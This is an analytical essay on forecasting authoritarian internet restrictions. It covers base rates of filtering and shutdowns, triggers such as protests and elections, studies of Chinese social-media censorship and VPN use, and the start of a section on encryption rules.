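A few governments went further than filtering and limited who could go online at all. *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas, 2003) compares eight countries: China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma (now Myanmar), the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. China and Cuba were both communist states that feared political use of the internet. China still promoted its rapid growth through the market and relied on filtering, monitoring and self-censorship, while Cuba rationed it as a scarce resource and tightly controlled public access. Burma was the most reluctant of the eight, and Egypt placed no real restrictions on the internet.

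Cuba and Burma had less to gain than the others. Kalathil (2003) points out in *Dot Com for Dictators* that an American embargo isolated Cuba, where most internet use took place in tourism and export industries. Many foreign investors shunned Burma because of its human rights record, and a 1996 decree there threatened people with prison for owning an unregistered telephone or computer. Governments that wanted foreign money felt pressure to open up. China had to accept foreign investment in telecommunications to join the World Trade Organization, and by 2003 Burma's neighbors were pressing it to loosen its rules.

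Economic isolation looks like a better warning sign than ideology, because China and Vietnam were also communist but did not ration internet access as Cuba did. This conclusion is based on only a handful of countries. Kalathil also writes that Cuba's government feared widespread internet use, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the rationing came from that fear and how much from the embargo.

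These cases don't establish a base rate of two in eight, because Kalathil and Boas chose countries that varied in size, wealth and approach to the internet and had enough published evidence. They also studied only regimes that were still in power. This excluded Indonesia, where students used email to coordinate protests that contributed to President Suharto's fall in 1998. Leaving out regimes that fell can make a technology look safer for rulers than it was. A country's place on the scale can also change quickly. Egypt went from no real restrictions in 2003 to a near-total shutdown in 2011.

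Phil Howard, who studies technology and politics, helped build a database of 606 incidents since 1995 in which a state disconnected parts of the network or blocked large amounts of traffic, sometimes around elections. Authoritarian regimes accounted for 52% of the incidents and established democracies for 39%. One government can cause dozens of incidents, so these figures do not show what share of authoritarian regimes have ever restricted the network this way.

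Outright refusal was very rare, and North Korea is the only clear case that has lasted. Ordinary North Koreans who have a computer or a phone can generally reach only a closed domestic network, while a small number of officials, specialists and foreigners can use the global internet. The Taliban banned the internet in Afghanistan in 2001 but lost power within months, so the ban did not last the year required for level 4. Cuba and Burma belong at level 3 because they let selected users connect.

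| What the government did | Known cases | Rough share of autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered political or social content (level 2) | 28 of 34 tested | 82% of those tested, perhaps 70% of all |
| Rationed access for years (level 3) | Cuba and Burma | At least 2% |
| Refused the internet (level 4) | North Korea | About 1% |

The last two rows use 81 autocracies as a convenient, approximate total. North Korea may not be among the 81, since it publishes few of the economic statistics that Rød and Weidmann's models require. Website tests also help little in a country where the public cannot go online. The governments that refuse a technology most firmly are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data, and a forecaster has to add them by hand.

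All these rates cover many years, while forecasting questions usually cover one. If 70% of autocracies began filtering over 15 years, and the chance was the same each year, then a country that had not yet started had a yearly chance of 1 − 0.3^(1/15), or about 8%. The true chance surely varied, and Hellmeier's results suggest that it was higher during unrest. The base rate also has to describe the same kind of event as the question. A government counted among the 28 if it blocked even a few obscure opposition sites, so an estimate of the chance that Vietnam will block a service as popular as ChatGPT in 2027 should start well below the rate for filtering in general.

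## Timing: what turns tolerance into alarm

The 8% yearly chance at the end of the last section is the same for every year, but rulers do not restrict technology at an even pace. Saudi Arabia filtered the internet before ordinary people could go online. Russia left most political content unblocked for years, then adopted a national blacklist within months of a large protest movement. Russia's blacklist followed a trigger, an event such as a protest wave or a contested election after which a regime tightens control. A forecaster who waits for a trigger in a country like Saudi Arabia may miss the restriction.

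### Saudi Arabia built its filters first

Saudi Arabia connected to the internet in 1994, and for almost five years the government reserved it for state universities, hospitals and research institutes. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Internet In The Mideast And North Africa*, King Fahd approved public access in 1997, and by May 1998 the Council of Ministers had issued rules on what people could do online. The government approved about forty private providers that November, and they began connecting customers in January 1999.

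During the delay, some 30,000 Saudis were already getting online by dialing providers abroad, by one 1998 estimate, at around two dollars a minute for calls to Europe or the United States. The government was withholding cheap access from the general public until it had filters in place, and officials said so openly. In February 1998, the head of the state science institute that would run the filters described the blocking system and added, "That is why we have not rushed into providing this service." The OpenNet Initiative's *Internet Filtering in Saudi Arabia in 2004* likewise concludes that filtering was a precondition for public access, which came more than three years later than in most Persian Gulf states.

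Neither account mentions a protest or an election that set this off. The motive is less clear than the timing. Officials talked mostly about pornography and religion, and in 2004 the OpenNet Initiative found that the filters blocked 98% of the pornographic sites it tested but only 3% of the political ones. But the government had also worried about anti-government propaganda, and one of the first sites it reportedly blocked belonged to exiled dissidents who accused the kingdom's rulers of corruption. Under the coding rules set out earlier, both motives should be recorded.

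### China blocked websites early and social media later

China first connected fully to the internet on April 20, 1994, for education and research, and the public began to go online in 1995. According to The China Story's *Major Global Websites Blocked in China*, the state developed the Great Firewall, its filtering system, over the next few years. From the start it blocked the sites of banned religious groups, supporters of Tibetan and Taiwanese independence, and some Western news organizations. Some of these blocks were reversible. The *New York Times* site, which censors had blocked in the 1990s, was available again by 2001, reportedly on President Jiang Zemin's orders.

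Meanwhile, the government was expanding the network as fast as it could. Xinhua's *White paper on the Internet in China* (2010), an official and flattering account, puts investment in internet infrastructure at 4.3 trillion yuan between 1997 and 2009. The number of users rose from 33 million in 2001 to 384 million at the end of 2009, or 28.9% of the population, and the government wanted to reach 45% within five years.

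It set that target just after its harshest year of censorship so far. YouTube had gone down temporarily in October 2007 and again during the Tibetan riots of March 2008, according to Business Insider's *Here are all the major US tech companies blocked*. In March 2009 it went down permanently. Olesen's *Chinese Web sites close amid tightening controls* (2009) reported that this happened shortly after the site carried a video purporting to show Chinese security officials mistreating Tibetans. In early June, just before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, users also lost access to Twitter, Flickr and Blogger, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *China Blocking Key Foreign Media Sites* (2009).

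Riots followed in July in Urumqi, the capital of the western region of Xinjiang, and killed at least 197 people. According to the OpenNet Initiative's *China*, the government responded by blocking Facebook, Twitter and other social media nationwide. Twitter was reported blocked in both June and July, so the June block was probably temporary. In Xinjiang, the government cut off internet access altogether, and it remained effectively severed for ten months. On the severity scale, the nationwide blocks are level 2 and the regional shutdown is level 3.

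### Russia tolerated an open network, then tightened

Russia's government tightly controlled television, radio and the press in the 2000s through ownership, subsidies and political favors, but it left the internet relatively free until 2012. Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023), in *Modelling temporal dynamics*, cite the view that officials then cared more about the internet's potential economic benefits than its political effects.

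Organizers used Facebook for large protests against Vladimir Putin and his party around the parliamentary and presidential elections of the winter of 2011–12. In July 2012, Putin signed a law requiring internet providers to block every site on a blacklist that a federal agency updated daily. Its stated aim was to protect children from material about drugs, suicide and pedophilia. Within two weeks of the law taking effect on November 1, the authorities had banned more than 180 sites, including Lurkmore, a humorous encyclopedia with pages that mocked Putin (Kerr 2014). Coding the law's motive from its text alone would record "child protection" and miss the more important political motive.

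More laws soon followed. By October 2014 the government had blocked opposition leader Alexei Navalny's blog, leading independent news sites, and social media groups that supported the new government in Ukraine. In 2019 Russia passed a "Sovereign Internet" law intended to isolate its network from foreign information, and after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the Kremlin closed the country's remaining independent media.

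### How long is the lag?

To compare these countries, the table treats use as widespread once it reaches 10% of the population, an arbitrary threshold. Saudi Arabia had 1.6 million users among some 21 million people at the end of 2003, just under 8%, so it probably reached 10% in 2004. China would have reached 10% around 2006 if use grew steadily between its 2001 and 2009 figures. The date for Russia is a rough estimate.

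| Country and restriction | 10% online | Restriction | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, national filters | 2004 | 1999 | −5 years |
| China, filtering of political websites | 2006 | Late 1990s | About −8 years |
| China, lasting blocks on foreign social media | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years |
| Russia, national blacklist | 2004 | 2012 | 8 years |

A negative lag means that the restriction came before mass use. China appears twice because its lag depends on which restriction counts as severe. The lags also depend on the dates and threshold used. The Internet Society dates China's blocks on internet services to 2002, which would change the three-year lag to minus four years. A threshold of 29% would instead reduce the three-year lag to roughly zero.

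With only three countries and so much room for choice in how to measure the lag, an average would be meaningless. Whether political filtering began before or after most people had used the internet is more informative. Saudi Arabia and China began well before, and Russia well after. It may also be better to measure the lag from the arrival of a particular service. When China permanently blocked YouTube in 2009, the internet had been open to the Chinese public for 14 years, but YouTube was only about four years old.

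### The gap between online and offline control

Many governments that jailed critics and censored newspapers did little to filter the internet, and Russia in the 2000s was an extreme case. Kerr measured this gap by comparing the OpenNet Initiative's filtering scores for 73 countries, on a scale from 0 to 4, with Freedom House's ratings of civil liberties, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point of offline repression went with 0.37 points more filtering, but repression accounted for only about 30% of the variation in filtering.

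The relationship was also lopsided. Countries with wide civil liberties rarely filtered much, while repressive countries ranged from almost no filtering to the maximum. A forecaster who knows that a regime censors its newspapers can therefore infer that it might censor a new technology, but not whether it has started to.

Some of the gap arises because the tests detect blocked sites, and several former Soviet governments had ways of interfering that left few traces. During Russian political campaigns in 2008–9 and 2011–12, supporters of the regime flooded opposition sites with traffic until they crashed. Kerr (2018), in *Information, Security, and Authoritarian Stability*, notes that such outages could pass for technical failures. "Largely open" is a fair description of what Russians could read, but Russia also had a system that let its security services tap internet traffic directly.

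Even so, most of the gap was probably real, and Kerr gives several reasons for it. Governments wanted economic growth from the internet and did not want to scare investors away. Many hybrid regimes relied on looking democratic, both to their own citizens and to foreigners, and open censorship would have damaged that image. Others lacked the skills to censor well. The small number of people online at first probably also mattered, since a ruler who controlled television could ignore the internet.

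These reasons weakened at about the same time. More people went online, and observers then gave the internet a prominent role in the 2009 protests in Iran, the Arab uprisings that began at the end of 2010, and the Russian demonstrations of 2011–12. Rulers who had thought of the internet as a source of growth began to see it as a danger. Restricting it was also getting easier, because companies were selling affordable censorship and surveillance systems and the international consensus against internet censorship was weakening. In terms of the inequality in the first section, the perceived risk of an open network (p′) rose and became easier to reduce.

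The alarm had some basis. Kuznetsova and Tolbert studied 151 countries from 1990 to 2020 and found that, up to 2010, growth in the share of people online was associated with more anti-government protests in non-democracies. From 2011 they found no such link, although growth in mobile phone subscriptions was still associated with slightly more protests. They conclude that autocrats had learned to control the technology.

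That conclusion fits the timing, but they also found that heavier internet censorship did little to weaken the link between internet access and protest, which is evidence against the simplest version of it. They suggest that propaganda and distraction may have worked where blocking did not. Connecting more people may also make little difference once most potential protesters are online. A ruler who tightened control after 2010 could have credited his censors with a calm that had other causes.

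### Triggers at home and abroad

The clearest pattern in the former Soviet region is that governments react quickly to protests at home. Kerr finds that they often adopted stricter internet policies in the months or year after a mass protest movement. Uzbekistan blocked many more sites after troops shot hundreds of protesters in Andijan in May 2005. Belarus tightened its controls after protests in 2006 and again in 2011. Kazakhstan cut local internet and mobile service after violently suppressing an oil workers' strike in December 2011.

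Protest and restriction both occurred in all of these cases, so the cases show that regimes can react quickly, but not that they are likely to. To calculate how often protest leads to restriction, a forecaster would also need to count the protests after which nothing changed, which nobody in this literature has done. Kerr writes in her 2014 paper that the global dataset this would require is beyond the paper's scope.

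Events abroad also worry rulers. In August 2011, the leaders of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of Russia and several other former Soviet states, met in Kazakhstan and endorsed plans to counter online threats. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, who chaired the alliance at the time, explicitly tied the plans to the Arab uprisings. Earlier that year, major Chinese web portals had blocked searches for "Egypt". Schneier reports that Hellmeier also found a link between internet filtering and upheaval in neighboring countries.

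Foreign events seem to be a weaker trigger than domestic ones, though the evidence is thin. China reacted narrowly to the uprising in Egypt, perhaps because it had already blocked Facebook and Twitter. In Russia, the summit produced plans, and the blacklist came after the domestic protests. But those protests began only about four months after the summit, so Russia might have passed a similar law without them. The uprisings abroad may also have made the protests at home look more dangerous than they would have a year earlier, in which case it makes little sense to attribute the law to just one of them.

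Attributing a restriction to a foreign event requires checking the dates. The China Story connects China's 2009 blocks to the Arab Spring, which did not begin until the end of 2010. Iran's disputed election of June 2009 is a more plausible influence. *ONI Presents Social Media Filtering Maps* (Heacock, 2009) reports that censors in both Iran and China targeted Twitter, Facebook and YouTube that summer.

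Some triggers can be predicted from the calendar. In China, 2009 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Tibetan uprising, the twentieth of Tiananmen, the tenth of the ban on the Falun Gong spiritual movement and the sixtieth of the founding of the People's Republic. A forecaster in 2008 could have identified 2009 as an unusually risky year, even though nobody could have predicted that year's Urumqi riots.

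### Shutdowns at African elections

Elections are the best-studied of the scheduled triggers. *Blocking the Bottleneck* (Freyburg and Garbe, 2018) covers all 33 presidential and parliamentary elections in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016 with available data on internet provider ownership. Governments shut down or disrupted the internet around the time of 10 of these elections.

They coded each election for three conditions: whether the country was an autocracy, whether people outside the government committed election violence, and whether the state owned a majority of at least one internet provider. State ownership matters because a government usually has to get companies to switch off the network. Counting the cases in their data table gives these shutdown rates.

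| Election violence | State-owned provider | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes | No | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| No | Yes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 11 |
| No | No | 0 of 2 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | | 9 of 11 | 1 of 22 |

Some country names in that table conflict with the results later in the article, apparently because a few rows were misaligned, but the counts do not depend on the names. The one democracy is Gabon in 2016, which Freedom House rated "not free". Counting it as an autocracy makes the totals 10 of 12 and 0 of 21.

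Freyburg and Garbe analyzed the data with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases that uses logic instead of averages. The researcher codes each condition as present or absent, looks for combinations that always come with the outcome, and then drops any condition that makes no difference. For example, if shutdowns occur in autocracies with a state-owned provider whether or not there is violence, the researcher drops violence from that combination. Freyburg and Garbe found that a shutdown occurred if the country was an autocracy with a state-owned provider, or if it had no state-owned provider but the election was violent. This rule fits all 33 elections.

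A perfect fit is limited evidence here because it rests on few elections. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight possible combinations, and five of these contain three elections or fewer. Even if the true chance of a shutdown were only 50%, three elections out of three would have shutdowns one time in eight. Across all autocracies, an observed shutdown rate of 9 in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The method also can't represent an outcome as merely likely, so a single new election could contradict the rule.

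A forecaster also may not know the value of the violence measure until after the shutdown, because it covers the period after the vote as well as the campaign. And the study counts blocking WhatsApp or Facebook, or a deliberate slowdown, as a shutdown. Some of the ten would be level 2 on the severity scale, so the 82% rate is too high for questions about a complete cutoff.

State ownership may matter less than the table suggests. Uganda's government had no majority stake in any provider in 2016, yet all the major ones obeyed its order to block social media on polling day. In a later summary, Freyburg and Garbe suggest that foreign-owned companies complied because they needed the government's goodwill, had well-connected local businessmen on their boards, or belonged in part to friendly governments such as Libya's. But Vodafone Uganda, whose owners were mainly British and Dutch, stayed online.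 A ruler who badly wants a shutdown can probably get most providers to comply without owning them.

African governments have used shutdowns more often since then. The researcher Tony Roberts reports 14 shutdowns in 2016, 28 in 2024, and 193 across 41 countries over the whole period (*Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa*, The Conversation, 2026). He says the total kept growing in 2025 but gives no figure. No full-year count exists yet for 2026, but the year already includes Iran's near-total wartime cutoff.

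The doubling does not mean that twice as many governments shut down the internet. Ethiopia alone accounts for 30 shutdowns in ten years and Sudan for 21. Many recent shutdowns are also smaller, aimed at a single province or website, and some happened because armies or foreign states destroyed equipment in wartime. To predict whether a particular government will act, the number of countries with shutdowns each year would be more useful than the number of shutdowns.

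### From triggers to a yearly chance

A forecaster can combine a base rate with a trigger in one line. Let t be the chance of a serious trigger, a the chance that the government imposes the restriction in the twelve months after one, and b the chance that it does so in a year without one. The yearly chance is then

t × a + (1 − t) × b

Nobody has directly measured *a*, the chance that an autocracy starts filtering in a year with a serious trigger, because nobody has counted the protests that didn't lead to filtering. But the base rate limits what *a* can be. The overall chance of starting to filter is 8% a year. Suppose a typical autocracy faces a serious trigger one year in five and has a 3% chance of starting to filter in a quiet year. Then *a* must be (0.08 − 0.8 × 0.03)/0.2, or 28%.

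| Situation | Chance of a trigger | Chance of restriction within a year |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0% | 3% |
| Typical year | 20% | 8% |
| Election that may well be disputed | 50% | About 16% |
| Mass protests have just occurred | 100% | 28% |

The 20% and the 3% are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. With a quiet-year chance of 1%, the figure after mass protests rises to 36%, and with 6% it falls to 16%. The calculation does rule out the 80% or 90% that people very often jump to when they see protests on the news. If triggers were this common and restriction followed them that reliably, far more autocracies would have started filtering each year than did.

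The delay between unrest and the government's response also affects the forecast. Putin signed the blacklist law about seven months after the first big demonstrations, so a question that closed at six months would have resolved No. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, a 28% chance over twelve months is about 15% over six. Temporary shutdowns need a separate, higher estimate because a government can order one overnight. For an election in an African autocracy, about 75% would be a reasonable starting estimate if the question also counts blocked social media.

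The formula works badly for governments that build their controls before the public gets access. Saudi Arabia's internet controls had no trigger, and the warning signs were administrative: a connection reserved for state institutions, a committee to choose what to block, and rules that sent all traffic through one gateway. All three were public at least seven months before the first ordinary customer went online.

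## Selectivity: what regimes restrict on social media and what they leave alone

Triggers help predict when a government will tighten control, but not what it will restrict. Most restrictions are partial. After riots that followed Indonesia's 2019 election, the authorities slowed uploads to WhatsApp and Facebook to limit the spread of images and videos, but text messages kept working, according to Lenz and colleagues. Governments also treat groups differently. *How Dictators Control the Internet* (Keremoğlu and Weidmann, 2020) cites evidence that ethnic groups shut out of political power systematically get less internet service.

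### What Chinese censors delete

China is the best-studied case because researchers found a way to collect social media posts before censors could delete them. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) used these posts to test two theories. The first is that censors delete criticism of the state. The second is that they delete posts about events that could lead to collective action (people acting together without the government's direction), even if the posts praise the government.

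The researchers downloaded 3,674,698 posts from 1,382 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, covering 85 topics that ranged from well-known dissidents to a video game. They analyzed a random sample of 127,283 and kept checking whether each post was still online. Censors deleted about 13% of all posts, mostly by hand and usually within a day. The deletion rate varied surprisingly little with the political sensitivity of the topic. Censors deleted 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive in advance, and 16% on those rated least sensitive.

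The event people were discussing mattered much more than whether their posts criticized the state. King and colleagues found 87 bursts of posting and identified the event behind each one. During bursts about collective action, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual. They also examined three collective action events, including protests in Inner Mongolia, and found that censors had deleted about 80% of the posts, both those that criticized the state and those that supported it. For three policy topics, including the one-child policy, censors had deleted about 10% of both kinds.

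Some of the deleted posts had nothing to do with politics. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumor that iodized salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors deleted posts about it. They also deleted a post defending the government's record on compensating people for demolished homes, because it discussed a bombing over the issue. But they left up a post calling the one-child policy "brutal" and another blaming the party for breaking its promise of democracy. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they deleted heavily all the time.

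These results are observational, so posts about protests might have differed from other posts in ways the researchers missed. The researchers also could not see posts that a site held back before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) addressed both problems with an experiment in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*. Between April and July 2013, they opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts written for the experiment. They randomly chose which accounts would support the government on a collective action event and criticize it on another subject, and which would do the reverse.

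Writing about a collective action event raised a post's chance of being censored by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether the post supported or opposed the government made no consistent difference. There was also no detectable effect from writing about two protests that fell just outside the definition of such an event, one on the streets of Hong Kong and one that spread only online. The censors seem to have cared mainly about crowds on the streets of mainland China.

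The experiment also found a cruder layer of control, software on 66 of the 100 sites that held some posts for review before publication. It held 40% of all the posts submitted, and 63% of those never appeared, so this stage blocked about a quarter of all submissions. The software relied largely on keywords and was slightly more likely to hold posts that supported the government. Such posts can contain sensitive keywords, as when a post praising an anti-corruption campaign repeats the word "corruption".

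Open criticism can also contribute to a cascade of protest by showing people that others are unhappy, but China's censors apparently considered this less dangerous than letting people know that others were already acting.

### How far the finding goes

King and colleagues define collective action broadly enough to include events involving people who have organized protests before, so they counted the release of an album by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. But a government that only wanted to silence a famous critic would also have deleted posts about the album. The protests in Inner Mongolia are much clearer evidence for the theory.

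The evidence on top leaders is also less precise than the overall result. President Xi Jinping's visit to a steamed bun shop in December 2013 set off a wave of online comment. Censors deleted 18% of the posts that criticized him (margin of error 13% to 22%) and 14% of those that supported him (8% to 22%). These ranges are wide enough that censors may have been noticeably harsher on his critics. Deletion is also only part of what critics risk. King and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study arrests, threats, or the self-censorship these produce.

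Later evidence fits the theory less well. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) lists government corruption among the most heavily censored topics in China in 2016. In the 2013 experiment, posts about corruption were no more likely to be censored than others. The 2016 list mainly describes news outlets, which may face stricter rules than ordinary users, but the government may also have become less tolerant.

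The government's reasons for tolerating criticism help predict how long it will do so. King and colleagues suggest that leaders in Beijing learn from complaints which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and other researchers argue that social media helps the state detect protests. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, by Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, treats knowing what people do and plan as a basic requirement for any dictator. If rulers tolerate open criticism for the information it provides, they will have less reason to tolerate it once they find a better source.

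The finding may also not apply outside China. Lenz and colleagues report that Turkey uses vague laws to demand the removal of posts that criticize political leaders, and Vietnam arrests prominent critics. I would expect a government whose censorship nobody has measured to target collective action, and probably criticism of the ruler too.

### The cost of blocking a popular service

A government needs the company's cooperation to delete posts. If a foreign company refuses, the government may have to block the whole service. Zuckerman described the risk of doing so, which is that it alienates people who only use the service for things like cat pictures.

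China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) tracked the result using posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people in the sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. That was still 53% of the original number, and these users could post only by getting around the block.

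Most of them probably used a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer abroad. In one day, one VPN app rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported that users of an online forum were at one point posting several VPN tutorials every minute. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the block, a rough figure that depends on how many users tag their location.

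When China blocked Instagram, people who used a VPN to get back on it could also reach everything else the government had blocked. New sign-ups to Twitter from China rose more than 600% on the day Instagram was blocked. The new users were less political than existing ones, and nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also got about 160,000 extra views that day, and pages about the Tiananmen Square crackdown were among those that gained readers.

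Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People downloaded a tool to keep doing what they did every day, and it also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. This is a more general danger for censors than the one Zuckerman described, because it does not require anyone to be angry at the government. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and the state rarely punishes evasion. A similar block would probably drive fewer people to VPNs in Turkmenistan, where using one can lead to prison.

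### Why free access changed so little

A blocked photo app could lead millions of people to bypass the firewall, but nearly half the students who were given a free tool for doing so in an experiment never used it. Chen and Yang studied 1,800 university students in Beijing, gave some of them the tool for 18 months, and recorded which foreign sites they visited. Fewer than 5% of the students who received no further encouragement used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

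Some students also received four months of newsletters about foreign news sites, along with quizzes that offered small cash prizes. Their reading of the *New York Times* in Chinese rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. They became more skeptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. About 23% of these newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Fear of punishment therefore seems unlikely to explain the earlier lack of interest. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how valuable the information was.

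The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Instagram users already wanted something that the firewall blocked, while most of the students did not. The people who joined Twitter after the Instagram block were not especially political either. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many of the people discussing him on Twitter had joined in the week of the block as in an ordinary week. But sign-ups that week had been about six times the normal rate, so each new user was roughly half as likely as usual to discuss him. The block still had a political effect because so many people signed up.

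This helps explain why a government may prefer light controls that some people can get around to a complete block. Chen and Yang note that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for circumvention tools. The government could have thoroughly disrupted these tools but usually didn't, presumably because businesses needed them. It could let companies and a few determined readers through with little political risk as long as most people did not want what the firewall hid.

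Such a system depends on demand for uncensored news staying low. In Chen and Yang's simulation, it survived when many more students received free access, partly because students passed on little of what they learned. A student whose roommate actively read foreign news and knew about an event was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about that event correctly. When every student in the simulation received both access and encouragement, enough of them sought out sensitive news to inform the whole student population. However, students at Beijing universities are not typical of China's population, and the simulation does not account for the government, which would have reason to respond to a large rise in evasion.

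Demand for VPNs can also rise without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the pandemic had a similar effect, because people follow the news closely in a crisis and come across political information as they do. Controls that people can get around may therefore be weakest when a ruler most needs them. A forecaster should expect a government with such controls to restrict VPNs more tightly in a crisis, and to avoid suddenly blocking popular services when it can. After a dispute in 2010, China slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright in 2014. VPN companies began reporting disruptions within two months of the Instagram block, though Hobbs and Roberts cannot tell whether the block caused them.

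### Domestic substitutes

A government can make a block less disruptive by ensuring that people have a domestic substitute, a local service under state control that offers much of what the blocked one did. When King and colleagues did their research, Chinese users had Renren instead of Facebook and Sina Weibo instead of Twitter, but Instagram had no clear equivalent. By 2017, the ten most visited websites in China were all domestic.

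Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a service has N users, a share s of them would be content with a substitute, and a share e of the rest would evade a block. The block then creates about

N × (1 − s) × e

people with a reason to get over the firewall. Hobbs and Roberts' higher estimate implies about 30 million Instagram users in China. With no substitute and an evasion rate of 53%, that comes to about 16 million people. If a Chinese photo app had satisfied 90% of them, it would have been about 1.6 million. The 90% is only an illustration, and real substitutes are rarely perfect, because people also lose their contacts and old posts when they move.

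A regime can also compel a domestic service to cooperate. China can fine or close sites that fail to censor, so the sites hire their own censors. While setting up a test site for their 2014 study, King and colleagues were advised to employ two or three censors for every 50,000 users, which implies between 50,000 and 75,000 censors at Chinese companies in total. Privately owned sites still had a commercial interest in attracting users, so they tended to publish posts first and delete them later, while government-run sites held back far more posts before publication.

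Smaller countries may struggle to copy this, since a social network needs many users and a lot of money. Iran has tried, and during the 2019 protests the authorities used its domestic network to replace global connections. When Ukraine blocked major Russian platforms in 2017 in response to Russian aggression, it aimed to push people toward domestic and Western alternatives. Western platforms would not suit an autocrat who wants to control what people post.

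### How methods vary with the regime

Lenz and colleagues' comparison shows which methods governments tend to use. They drew 20 countries at random, five from each of Freedom House's three ratings of internet freedom and five that it had not rated. The table counts the countries where they judged each method to be a main one. It groups Spain with the free countries and Syria with the unfree ones, and puts the three countries with the lowest scores for political freedom, Turkmenistan, Eritrea and North Korea, in a separate group.

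| Countries | Law | Filtering | Flooding with propaganda | Denying access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free (6) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly free (5) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Not free (6) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Lowest scores (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

These counts look more like accumulation than the sliding scale that Lenz and colleagues describe. Unfree governments use the law as much as free ones do, and add filtering and propaganda. Only the least free governments drop most of the other methods, since a country with hardly any internet users has little to filter.

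Propaganda separates free countries from the rest most clearly. Filtering separates them less well because Italy, Canada and Spain also filter. The groups are small, and the judgements rest on other people's research, which is limited for closed countries. The table is therefore better for guessing a government's usual method than for estimating how often it will use a given method.

### A rule for predicting targets

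Four features of a service help predict how an autocracy will treat it: how useful it is for organizing collective action, how many people use it for apolitical purposes, whether those users have a substitute, and how much leverage the state has over the supplier. The state has leverage if it can make the company comply by threatening to withhold a license, arrest local staff or close a market the company does not want to lose.

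| Use for organizing | Leverage over the supplier | Cost to apolitical users | Likely measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Any | Little political restriction |
| High | Strong | Any | Removal of selected content |
| High | Weak | Low, because users are few or a substitute exists | Lasting block |
| High | Weak | High | Slowdown or temporary block around a trigger |

Weibo fits the second row because the Chinese state could make it delete posts. Facebook in Vietnam also fits that row, even though it is foreign. China's 2009 blocks on Facebook and Twitter fit the third row. Indonesia's 2019 slowdown looks like the fourth, although the comparison is looser because Indonesia's politics are freer.

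China's lasting block of Instagram in 2014 does not fit the rule. Instagram was popular and hard to replace, so the rule predicts only a slowdown or a short interruption. Hobbs and Roberts point to reports that the government feared pictures of Hong Kong police using tear gas on protesters. With protests already under way, stopping those pictures quickly may have seemed worth driving millions of people to VPNs. Once a trigger has occurred, a forecaster should therefore give more weight to collective action and less to the drawbacks of a block.

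The rule comes from the same cases it explains, so its fit to them is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. It also ranks measures by likelihood without giving their probabilities, so a forecaster still has to start from base rates to estimate those. The rule is useful in practice because a forecaster can often see the features change before the restriction arrives. Indonesia, for example, requires platforms to register with the government, which increases the government's leverage over them. A law like that makes content removal more likely. Heavy state investment in a domestic rival makes a block of the foreign service more likely, because the block would be less disruptive.

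## Encryption: restricting what the state cannot read

A government can make a company delete posts because the company can see them. With end-to-end encryption, the company that carries a message cannot read it, so a government that threatens the company's license or arrests its staff achieves little unless the company redesigns the service.

Rulers can't simply keep encryption out, because banks, businesses and government ministries need it to stop thieves and foreign spies from reading payments, trade secrets and official messages. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, pointed out that encryption protects medical and financial records and also lets people report human rights abuses anonymously. The same mathematics makes both possible, so a ruler worried about losing power sees both a large benefit and a large added risk in encryption.

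A ruler has some control over who holds the keys. When a customer logs in to a bank, encryption protects the data on its way there, but the bank can read it and give it to the police. He can therefore encourage this kind of encryption and restrict end-to-end encryption. China has done roughly this.

### China's rules on encryption

In October 1999, the Chinese government published Directive No. 273, which effectively banned foreign encryption products. The directive also required official approval for every other encryption product and let inspectors demand a company's source code (Laskai and Segal, 2019, *The Encryption Debate in China*). Strict enforcement would have prevented Microsoft from selling Windows 2000 in China, according to *China Reverses Harsh Internet Rules, Easing Threat to Trade* (Forney, 2000).

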